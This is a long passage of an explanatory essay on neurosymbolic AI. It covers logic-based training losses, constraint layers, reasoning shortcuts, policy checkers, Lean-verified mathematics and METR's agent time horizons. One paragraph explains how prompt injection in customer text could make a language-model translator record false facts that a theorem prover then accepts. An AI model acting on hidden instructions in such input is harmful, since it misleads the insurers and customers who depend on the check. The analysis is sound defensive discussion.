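Semantic loss is most useful when labels are scarce, because the rule that each picture should get exactly one label also applies to unlabeled pictures. With only 100 labeled examples of handwritten digits, it raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 percent. However, the network reached 96.3 percent with a penalty that discouraged undecided predictions and contained no logical rule. When all the examples had labels, semantic loss made almost no difference.

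Xu and colleagues also tested the penalty on harder rules. In one task, a network had to mark the shortest path through a small grid with some connections missing. The penalty raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7 to 70 percent, and the share that were entirely correct from 5.6 to 28.5 percent. In another task, a network had to rank people's preferences for four kinds of sushi, and the share of valid rankings rose from 2.7 to 55.3 percent. These are large gains, but 30 percent of the paths and 45 percent of the rankings still broke the rules.

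Logic Tensor Networks work with degrees of truth instead of the probability that a rule holds. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) describes a logic in which every formula has a value between 0 and 1, and networks supply the values for basic statements such as "this application is approved". *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the formula for a statement about every object in a group:

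$$\text{truth of "every"} = 1-\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-u_i)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Here n is the number of objects, uᵢ is the degree to which the statement holds for object i, and p controls strictness. Suppose the statement holds completely for nine objects and not at all for the tenth. The truth value of the claim that it holds for all ten is 0.9 when p is 1, 0.68 when p is 2 and 0.21 when p is 10. In ordinary logic, that claim would be false. Partial truth gives backpropagation something to improve, but a safety rule that is 90 percent true still fails in some cases.

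Xu and colleagues object that degrees of truth can depend on a rule's wording. In one common version of fuzzy logic, "and" means multiplication, so if A has the value 0.5, "A and A" has the value 0.25. When they tried to build a fuzzy version of their rule for comparison, one wording gave the value 1 for every output, so the network could learn nothing from it. Semantic loss avoids this problem because two rules with the same meaning have the same probability.

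### Rules inside the system

DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) keeps the rules in a logic program that runs whenever the system gives an answer. It is a programming language in which a network can supply the probabilities of basic facts. In its usual demonstration, the system sees two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. Suppose the network gives 0.9 to 3 and 0.1 to 8 for the first image, and 0.8 to 5 and 0.2 to 6 for the second. The sum is 8 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 9 with probability 0.18, 13 with probability 0.08 and 14 with probability 0.02. If the correct sum is 8, training raises the probabilities of 3 and 5, although nobody has labeled either digit.

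The DeepProbLog program contains addition as a rule over variables, which is what Marcus asks for, and the rule applies to any pair of digits. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) contrasts this with semantic loss, whose simpler logic has no such variables. DeepProbLog guarantees that the sum follows from the digits, but not that the network has classified the digits correctly. It calculates the answer with a compiled circuit, so it has to perform computationally demanding exact inference both in training and in use.

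Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built a constraint layer that can replace the last layer of an ordinary network. For an input x and a set of labels y, it computes

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,c(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

The network supplies q, the probability of the labels before the rule applies. The factor c is 1 if the labels satisfy the rule and 0 if they don't, and Z is the total probability of all label combinations that satisfy it, which was 0.488 for the traffic light. That example treated the labels as independent, but q can also represent labels that tend to occur together, such as "pedestrian" and "crossing". Ahmed and colleagues report that the layer was more accurate than competing methods at finding paths, ranking preferences and sorting items into nested categories, and that it never broke a rule. Like DeepProbLog,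 the layer is practical only for rules that compile into a circuit of manageable size.

### Road scenes with 243 rules

The best-known test on realistic data is *ROAD-R*, a collection of 22 driving videos. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 rules for the 41 labels that a detector can attach to a road user or traffic light. For example, a light can't be red and green at once, and anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. They ran six of the best detectors at the time, and more than 90 percent of each detector's predictions broke at least one rule.

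This figure probably overstates how often the detectors made contradictory predictions. One rule requires a detector to name at least one kind of road user or light, and another requires it to give a location for anything that isn't a light. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly those two rules, and most predictions broke roughly two. Many of the violations may therefore have occurred because the detector wasn't confident enough to assign a label. But all six detectors sometimes labeled a light both red and green, which is a real contradiction. More accurate detectors did not reliably break fewer rules.

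Giunchiglia and colleagues then added a fuzzy-logic penalty during training, a solver that corrected each finished prediction, or both. The table shows results for the detector that did best overall, with accuracy scored from 0 to 100.

| Version of the detector | Accuracy | Always satisfies the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.78 | No |
| Training penalty | 31.78 | No |
| Correction that changes as few labels as possible | 30.56 | Yes |
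| Correction that favors keeping the more reliable labels | 30.78 | Yes |
| Training penalty and reliability-based correction | 31.81 | Yes |

The penalty produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy but never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule, even at a hundred times its lowest weight. Compliance with the rules came entirely from the solver, which took about a thousandth of a second at most, although the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. Giunchiglia and colleagues report the best result from several settings for each method, so the small differences in accuracy call for some caution.

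Almost five million combinations of labels satisfy all 243 rules, so an output can comply and still be wrong. If a detector labels a light both red and green, the solver has to drop one label, but the rule doesn't determine which. The solver could keep "green" for a red light and still satisfy the rule. The list also lacked some sensible rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the car, because the human annotations sometimes broke it.

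### Constraints on text and actions

Grammar-constrained decoding applies a similar idea to language models. Before each new token, a program checks the text so far and blocks every token that would make a valid result impossible, and the model chooses among the rest. If the grammar describes a data format or a programming language, the finished text will have valid syntax. Chiatti and colleagues group such methods with layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability.

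Forcing a model to produce valid syntax can distort its answer. Suppose a model deciding an insurance claim would, without constraints, write "approve with conditions" with probability 0.54, "approve" with probability 0.06 and "refuse" with probability 0.40. The form accepts only "approve" or "refuse". A program that enforces this rule word by word lets the model choose "approve" as the first word with probability 0.60, then blocks "with conditions", so the model gives unconditional approval 60 percent of the time. A layer that applied the rule to whole answers would instead give approval a probability of 0.06/0.46, or 13 percent. Neither method can produce the model's most probable answer, "approve with conditions", because the form doesn't accept it.

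A grammar that requires the first token to be the answer also prevents a model from writing the intermediate steps that extend what a transformer can compute. Developers can avoid this by letting the model reason freely and applying the grammar only to the final answer. To measure any harm from the grammar itself, an experiment should test the same model on the same questions with and without the grammar, and allow equal room for reasoning. It should also score the content of each answer separately from its format, so that an unconstrained model doesn't lose points for a misplaced bracket.

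A shield is a program that constrains an agent's actions, much as a constraint layer constrains labels. It checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces any that would violate a formal specification. Marra and colleagues point out that a shield can also operate during training, when an agent that learns by trial and error might otherwise try something dangerous.

The guarantee depends on assumptions about sensors and surroundings. A warehouse robot moving at 2 meters per second that can slow down by 1 meter per second every second needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 meters to stop, so a shield might make it brake whenever an obstacle comes that close. On a wet floor where the brakes are half as effective, the robot needs 4 meters and will hit the obstacle even though the shield met its specification. Engineers can assume weaker brakes, but the robot will then stop more often than it needs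 to.

A shield may also have to look several steps ahead, because an action can be harmless in itself but leave no safe action afterwards. With five possible actions at each step, there are nearly ten million sequences of ten steps. Good algorithms avoid examining them all, but looking further ahead can still make the calculation much harder.

| Method | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on | Main cost |
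|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | Nothing about any single output | No guarantee | Calculating the rule's probability in training |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Nothing about any single output | No guarantee | Choosing and tuning the fuzzy operations |
| DeepProbLog | The answer follows from the network's symbols | Correct rules | Logical inference in training and use |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | Every output satisfies the rule | A correct rule | Building and running the circuit |
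| Grammar-constrained decoding | Finished text fits the grammar | A correct grammar | Checking the possible tokens at each step |
| Shield | Every permitted action meets the specification | Accurate sensors and a valid model of the surroundings | Looking ahead before each action |

### Rules satisfied with the wrong meanings

All these guarantees concern symbols, and a network can attach the wrong meanings to them. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) give the example of the driving system that learned to label pedestrians as red lights, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They call this a reasoning shortcut, because the learned meanings fit the training answers as well as possible but aren't the intended ones. More training on the same task may not remove a shortcut, since the intended meanings would not score any better.

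Marra and colleagues give an even simpler case. A network is given three images of digits and told only that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule without learning to read digits by labeling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes such trivial solutions from unintended interpretations like the mislabeled pedestrians.

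Marconato and colleagues show how to count shortcuts. Suppose a system reads three yes-or-no symbols and reports whether an odd number of them are "yes". There are eight combinations, four odd and four even. The system can misread any combination as another of the same kind and still answer correctly, so 4⁸ = 65,536 ways of reading the symbols always give the right answer, but only one reads them all correctly. Training on every combination doesn't help. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules, which let some concepts be swapped without affecting whether the rules hold.

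These shortcuts are common in practice too. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and a system with semantic loss on this task until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each kind, and all of the models used a shortcut. When the task was to add two digits, with all possible pairs in the training data, 83 to 100 percent of the models used one.

### Remedies and their limits

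Marconato and colleagues removed the shortcuts in both tasks by making the system read each symbol separately, which a developer can do by using the same network for each one. In the odd-or-even task, the network then either reads every symbol correctly or reverses them all. Reversing all three symbols turns an odd count into an even one, so only the correct reading gives the right answers. Using the same network for each symbol is another form of the weight sharing that would have helped Marcus's copying network.

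Reading each digit separately was not enough when the training data left out many combinations. In a harder version of digit addition, the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The systems could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right. Marconato and colleagues tried labeling digits directly, requiring the network to reconstruct the image, and rewarding it for using the whole range of digits. The scores below combine precision and recall, and 100 is perfect.

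| System | Sums, no extra remedy | Digits, no extra remedy | Sums, all three remedies | Digits, all three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

The system with semantic loss got nearly every sum right but misread almost every digit, so checking only the sums would not have revealed the errors. None of the three remedies worked reliably alone.

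Training on a second task can help more. For example, 2 and 4 have the same sum as 3 and 3 but a different product. When Marconato and colleagues trained the systems to predict both sums and products of a few digits, the scores for reading digits rose from about 0 with sums alone to more than 98. However, developers need to find a second task that rules out the remaining shortcuts, which may be harder for a driving system than for arithmetic.

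On real driving scenes, DeepProbLog had to choose actions using 21 concepts, such as whether the road was clear. Its actions always complied with its safety rules, but it scored 71.4 for actions and only 39.4 for concepts. Training it with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A rival model that also learned from concept labels, but did not guarantee compliance with the rules, scored 70.8 for actions and 62.1 for concepts. On this test, the logic ensured compliance but did not make the system better at recognizing what was on the road.

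Labels are the most direct remedy, but they are expensive, and these hybrids were appealing largely because they needed few. Developers can instead get concepts from a large pretrained model. Such a model was probably trained on many examples of pedestrians and is less likely to confuse them with traffic lights, though Marra and colleagues warn that its own errors about concepts may carry over. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) concludes that many tasks don't contain enough information to teach the right concepts. For those tasks, developers have to add information from another source, because a better solver won't supply it.

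### Checking answers against a written policy

Amazon Web Services' Automated Reasoning checks apply formal logic to language models' answers. They translate an organization's policy into logical rules, translate an answer into the same logic and test whether the two agree. This can catch mistakes that a grammar can't, because a grammar constrains only the form of an answer. But both translations have to preserve the meaning of the original text.

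Suppose a travel policy covers cancellation when a relative falls ill, and it defines "relative" to exclude cousins. A customer cancels because a cousin who is "like a brother" to him is ill. The check can go wrong in at least two ways, even if the solver's logic is flawless. The solver will approve the claim if the translated rules omit the exclusion, or if the rules are right but the translation of the claim records the cousin as a brother.

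Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, calls deciding what to prove by far the hardest part of the work (*El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico*, interview in El Español, January 2026). Language models make this easier by reading documents and drafting the rules, though imperfectly. Cook adds that every proof rests on assumptions, and that turning ambiguous human language into exact logic remains unsolved.

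A single accuracy figure for such a checker can therefore be misleading. If 950 of 1,000 answers are right, a checker that approves everything is 95 percent accurate but catches no errors. A useful test would start from ordinary documents and answers, include both translations, and report how many wrong answers the checker approves, how many right ones it rejects, and how many it can't decide.

A similar system for insurance claims, described in *ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025), suggests that the gains come partly from people correcting the logical rules. Peer and Stabinger work for Otera, a company that builds such systems. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, translate a policy's terms into logic once, in advance. A smaller model then translated each claim into facts, and a theorem prover decided whether the policy covered it. Without human help, the system was competitive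 with leading reasoning models. After people corrected the rules, it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than 10 percentage points.

The corrections clearly mattered a great deal. To find out what the prover added, an experimenter would have to give the larger model the same corrected rules in plain language. In the earlier results on business databases, a document of definitions accounted for most of the improvement, which suggests that plain-language rules could close much of the gap. Still, formal rules, like a planner's table of actions, are easier to repair than a prompt, where a change may affect unrelated cases.

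Peer and Stabinger also report that the system always gives the same result for the same claim and is immune to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a model in its input. Consistency is valuable, but a system with a wrong rule will wrongly reject every claim the rule covers. The immunity seems overstated. Hidden instructions can't change the prover's rules, but a language model still reads the customer's text, and if it records a false fact, the prover will accept it.

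*Position* (2026) argues that a symbolic verifier remains necessary even when a language model does the translating, because neural judges approve too many wrong answers to keep violations below 1 percent. This is a good argument for using a solver once the problem is in logical form, but the 1 percent limit should apply to the whole process, including translation. If the relevant rules are correct for 98 percent of claims, the facts are correct for 95 percent, and the two kinds of error are independent, both are correct for only 93.1 percent of claims (0.98 × 0.95). Some of the remaining claims will get the right decision by luck. A perfect prover can't correct the others, so further improvement requires better translation or people who check it.

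## Comparisons of tools, formal proof and unaided reasoning in mathematics

A mathematical problem is usually much easier to translate into exact logic than an insurance policy. This has let developers build hybrid systems that check every step of a mathematical argument, while others have given similar problems to neural networks with no symbolic help. No other field offers such a direct comparison of the two approaches, although the companies involved have published little about how they trained their models.

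### A tool call, step by step

Suppose someone asks a language model how many whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 11. If the model has access to a Python interpreter, it can write a short program that counts the numbers meeting both conditions. The harness detects the tool call, pauses the model and passes the program to the interpreter, which runs it and returns 1,299. The harness adds this result to the model's context window, and the model then writes its answer. If the model had left out the condition about 11, the interpreter would have returned 1,428 without reporting an error.

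Multiplication shows why tools help language models. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) noted that the models were much better at multiplying four-digit numbers than six-digit ones. He loosely compared them to a times table that stops at 12 × 12. A code interpreter multiplies numbers of either size exactly.

Two early systems were built around this idea. In the Program-Aided Language model (PAL), a language model turns a question into Python code and then puts the result into words, as Scientific American describes. In Logic-LM, a 2023 system, the model translates the question into logical formulas and a solver derives the answer. Belle and Marcus consider this an effective remedy for made-up answers, particularly in mathematics and puzzles. But the translation has to include facts that people leave unsaid. Given that Ann is older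 than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, a solver can't conclude that Ann is older than Carl unless the translation also states that "older than" is transitive.

Early models were bad at such translations. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question into CycL, the logical language of Cyc. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a particular date. Scientific American reports that the translation amazed the Cyc team at first, but they then noticed that it had the date touching the blue object instead of the person. Chiatti and colleagues warn of another risk in longer tasks. When a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, a method called ReAct, an early mistake in choosing a tool or reading its output can spoil the later steps. Models have become much better at writing formal code since GPT-3, and in 2026 some wrote long proofs that a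 computer could check.

### How Lean checks a proof

An interpreter can test a claim on many numbers, but that doesn't prove the claim for every number. Lean can check a general proof, such as the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "n is even" means that n = r + r for some whole number r. The proof starts with two even numbers, a = k + k and b = m + m. It then sets r = k + m and uses the rules of addition to show that a + b = (k + m) + (k + m). Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic rules. The kernel would reject the proof if it used r = k + m + 1 instead.

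Because a formal proof uses variables, one check covers infinitely many cases. It also doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Even if a neural network makes thousands of bad attempts, the user only has to trust the kernel that checks them.

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) discusses the limits of the kernel's approval. An author can write "sorry" to leave a gap in a proof, or add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Both are easy to search for. It is harder to notice that the theorem has been stated wrongly. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes" in the formal version, there would be a one-line proof, since every even number n is 1 + (n − 1). Lean would accept this proof, even though it has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

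### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic deduction engine. Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine derives what it can from these facts. If that doesn't complete the proof, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as the midpoint D of the side BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can deduce that the angles at B and C are equal. Because the engine makes every deduction, a bad addition by the model wastes time but can't make the proof wrong.

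AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works on problems outside geometry. Its language model guides a search through possible proofs in Lean, which verifies them. Symbolic programs also generated artificial training examples for both systems' networks.

In July 2024, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, which was enough for a silver medal. But people had first translated the problems into formal language, which Marcus called "a kind of cheat". He admired the systems and thought they proved that networks and symbols can work well together, but he did not think a system that needed human translators was really autonomous.

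### The 2025 olympiad without tools

A year later, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems in the 2025 olympiad. Google DeepMind also reported a gold-level result that year for a system that answered in ordinary language. The table compares OpenAI's account, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, with Google DeepMind's result from 2024.

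| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | OpenAI's model (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the problems | Formal translations by people | Ordinary language |
| Symbolic tools while solving | Lean and a geometry engine | None |
| Form of the proofs | Formal | Ordinary language |
| Who or what checked them | Lean and the geometry engine | Three former olympiad medalists |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

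OpenAI's model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the contestants and no internet access, but its score of 35 out of 42 points comes from an internal test. The two exams were also different, and the later system benefited from another year of progress, so we can't conclude from the table that removing the symbolic components helped.

Comparing only results from 2025 is fairer. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs for five of that year's problems. OpenAI's unaided model solved the same number, but experts had to read its proofs, whereas a computer could check Harmonic's.

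OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. In an interview with Scientific American, two of its developers discussed this as a step towards solving hallucination. A reliable solver should decline when it has no proof, though one case doesn't show how often the model would do so.

The model's training is less clear. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, said that it had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). He added that it wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a special evaluation framework. His statements don't settle whether the underlying model had learned from formal proofs earlier. Marcus called the result impressive and asked how the architecture differed from earlier ones, what each problem cost and how OpenAI had prepared the training data, but the company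 did not say.

### Research problems

Olympiad problems are new each year, but their types are familiar and the organizers know the solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten research-level problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Scientific American reported that some mathematicians were shocked that AI could produce even a few valid proofs, while others thought the models had struggled. A second round in June, with entries from OpenAI and three university groups, was reported under the headline *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

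A more impressive result had come in May. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, an essay on Marcus's own newsletter, pointed out that researchers had long combined language models with other mathematical software to explore problems systematically. It argued that the result was news because OpenAI's model had done such exploration through written reasoning, without the usual intricate scaffolding.

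On August 1, OpenAI published ten more results, each with a Lean proof. The company says nobody had made progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments and says that OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs.

### The 722 manuscripts

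On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the manuscripts to an unreleased internal model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and took on average as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

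*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The paper puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 percent. OpenAI warned that some of the results without such a proof could contain errors.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. The company says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on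 the wrong sign.

Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs not verified in Lean. Some manuscripts are difficult to check. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

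The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised make up 2.4 percent of the total, but that figure covers only issues found within a day. The release also omits how many false proofs the model wrote, which matters more for reliability. Suppose all 372 published results are correct and OpenAI discarded the model's other claims. If the model claimed to have solved 400 of the 4,000 problems, 93 percent of its claims were right. If it claimed to have solved 2,000, fewer than 19 percent were. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. This list would be most useful if it separated the problems where the model gave up from those where it offered a wrong proof.

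### Finding a proof and certifying it

Finding a proof means producing a correct argument, while certifying it means giving other people good reason to believe the argument is correct. AlphaProof does both together, because Lean checks candidate proofs during the search. OpenAI says that for its largest results, the model finds an argument first and the formalization follows.

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* and Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) give OpenAI's figures for three of them.

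| Claimed result | Finding the proof | Formalizing it in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down | About 88 hours | 17 hours, including verification |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how fast a program can solve certain logic problems, is false | Finished October 16 | Finished the next day |
| The local smoothing conjecture, about how waves concentrate, is true | Finished October 18 | Finished the next day |

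Certifying the Navier–Stokes proof took only about a sixth of the total time. A network can do much of the translation into formal language, and the kernel will normally reject a badly translated step. This is a big advantage over the insurance checkers, where a mistake in any translated rule could go unnoticed. In mathematics, people only have to check that the formal theorem and its definitions match the original problem. But four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the problems.

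A formal proof can certify a theorem without certifying the written proof that accompanies it. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to its written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem but differs in content from the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has certified the theorem but not the argument that mathematicians have been trying to follow.

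Lean also can't determine whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers missed by the person who maintains the list of Erdős problems. The announcement was therefore wrong even if every solution was correct.

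### Consequences for the three versions

OpenAI's olympiad result counts against the model version. OpenAI says a general-purpose language model worked for hours without tools and solved five of the six problems, none of which it had seen before. Marcus wrote in 2024 that language models "literally can't sanity-check their own work", which is hard to reconcile with five complete proofs. Supporters of the model version can reply that OpenAI hasn't described the architecture, so outsiders can't rule out a built-in mechanism for handling variables. Six problems are also too few to establish reliability. A model with an independent 60 percent chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of six about 23 percent of the time.

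The system version needs a longer test, and the manuscripts without Lean proofs could provide part of one. Suppose experts checked 100 of them, chosen at random, and found no serious errors. If the true error rate were 3 percent, this would happen less than 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the rate would probably be lower. The sample would need to include the proofs OpenAI discarded, since a user without a checker would receive those too. Experimenters would also need to know which tools the model had. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but a single agent can still run code. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat even the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can rerun the model.

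The evidence is strongest for the claim that symbolic components are useful, at least for certifying proofs. A few hours of computing can spare experts a great deal of reading and catch errors like the one that affected three manuscripts. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues propose Lean as a remedy for the unreliability of language models in research in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced its Lean-verified manuscripts first. There is less evidence that formal methods help a system find more proofs, since Harmonic and OpenAI each solved five olympiad problems.

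### Training against a formal checker

Supporters of symbolic AI also reply that a network without tools may owe its skill to a symbolic program that graded its work in training. Reinforcement learning on proofs requires grading a very large number of attempts, and as the mathematician Terence Tao said in June 2025, "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". Lean can grade formal proofs by computation alone. Lenat and Marcus had made a similar suggestion in 2023, to use symbolic systems as a source of truth to push language models towards correct answers.

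It would be reasonable to call such training neurosymbolic, and the gain in skill would support the usefulness version. But it wouldn't support the system version, which requires a symbolic component while the system runs, not just during training. It wouldn't support the model version either, because the network would have learned its methods from feedback instead of having them built in.

Researchers could measure how much the checker contributes by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, one rewarded using Lean and the other using a neural grader, and then testing both without tools on new problems. Tworek's remarks suggest that OpenAI got good results in 2025 without relying on a formal checker, but are too brief to establish this.

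### Fields without an exact checker

Lean can check a proof, but no program can check in the same way whether a court will enforce a contract or whether a patient should have an operation. Software is an intermediate case, because tests can show that a program works, but only on the inputs tried. Tworek said that the reinforcement learning system behind the olympiad result also helped train both ChatGPT Agent, a general assistant, and a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for nearly ten hours. The contest result shows that the training works beyond mathematics, but programs can score contest entries automatically too. Marcus's question about how well these abilities transfer to other sciences therefore remains open.

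Outside mathematics, a hybrid either loses its exact checker or has to rely on a translation into formal language that may be wrong. An unaided network can still write long arguments about contracts or operations, but its developers no longer have an easy, exact way to grade them in training, and its users find it harder to tell which are wrong.

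## The record of deployed agents and self-driving cars

People who let an agent handle refunds, or who ride in a driverless car, can't have Lean check every decision, but they can look at how often the system has gone wrong. That record covers real conditions, including some no developer thought to test, but it describes the whole system. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the model, the harness, the permissions and the instructions may all have contributed, and a count of such errors doesn't show how much each one did.

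Companies publish few such counts for agents, so most of the evidence comes from tests that imitate real work.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers pay skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and security, and record how long each one takes. They then run an agent six times on every task and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Agents usually work several times faster.

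In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3 hours. A company that could accept one failure in five would therefore have to give it tasks less than a fifth as long. Many companies need far fewer failures than that. If h is the 50% horizon, a curve of the kind METR uses has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

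where t is the human time for a task and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons of 16 and 3 hours imply that β is about 0.83. The same curve would then put the 90% horizon at a little over an hour and the 99% horizon at about four minutes. The last two figures are only an illustration. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

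The 16-hour estimate is uncertain too. The Decoder reports a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. In a separate statistical analysis, METR (2026) found that most other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models and often raise the 80% horizons, so the true gap may be narrower than 16 hours to 3.

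Much of the gap between the two horizons comes from differences between tasks, rather than from an agent doing a task correctly one day and failing at it the next. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

METR finds very similar trends for the two horizons, which means that agents are becoming more reliable at tasks of any fixed length. Capability is still outrunning reliability when measured in hours, because the gap between the horizons grows as both get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This is encouraging for people who think scale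 is enough, although the agents had tools throughout.

Work that no program can grade is a harder test. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. Models designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

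Data from inside companies may be even less favorable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares OpenAI's figures for its own research work with forecasts based on METR's chart. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks favor tidy tasks, and METR has also found that agents do worse on messier ones.

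### The same task five times

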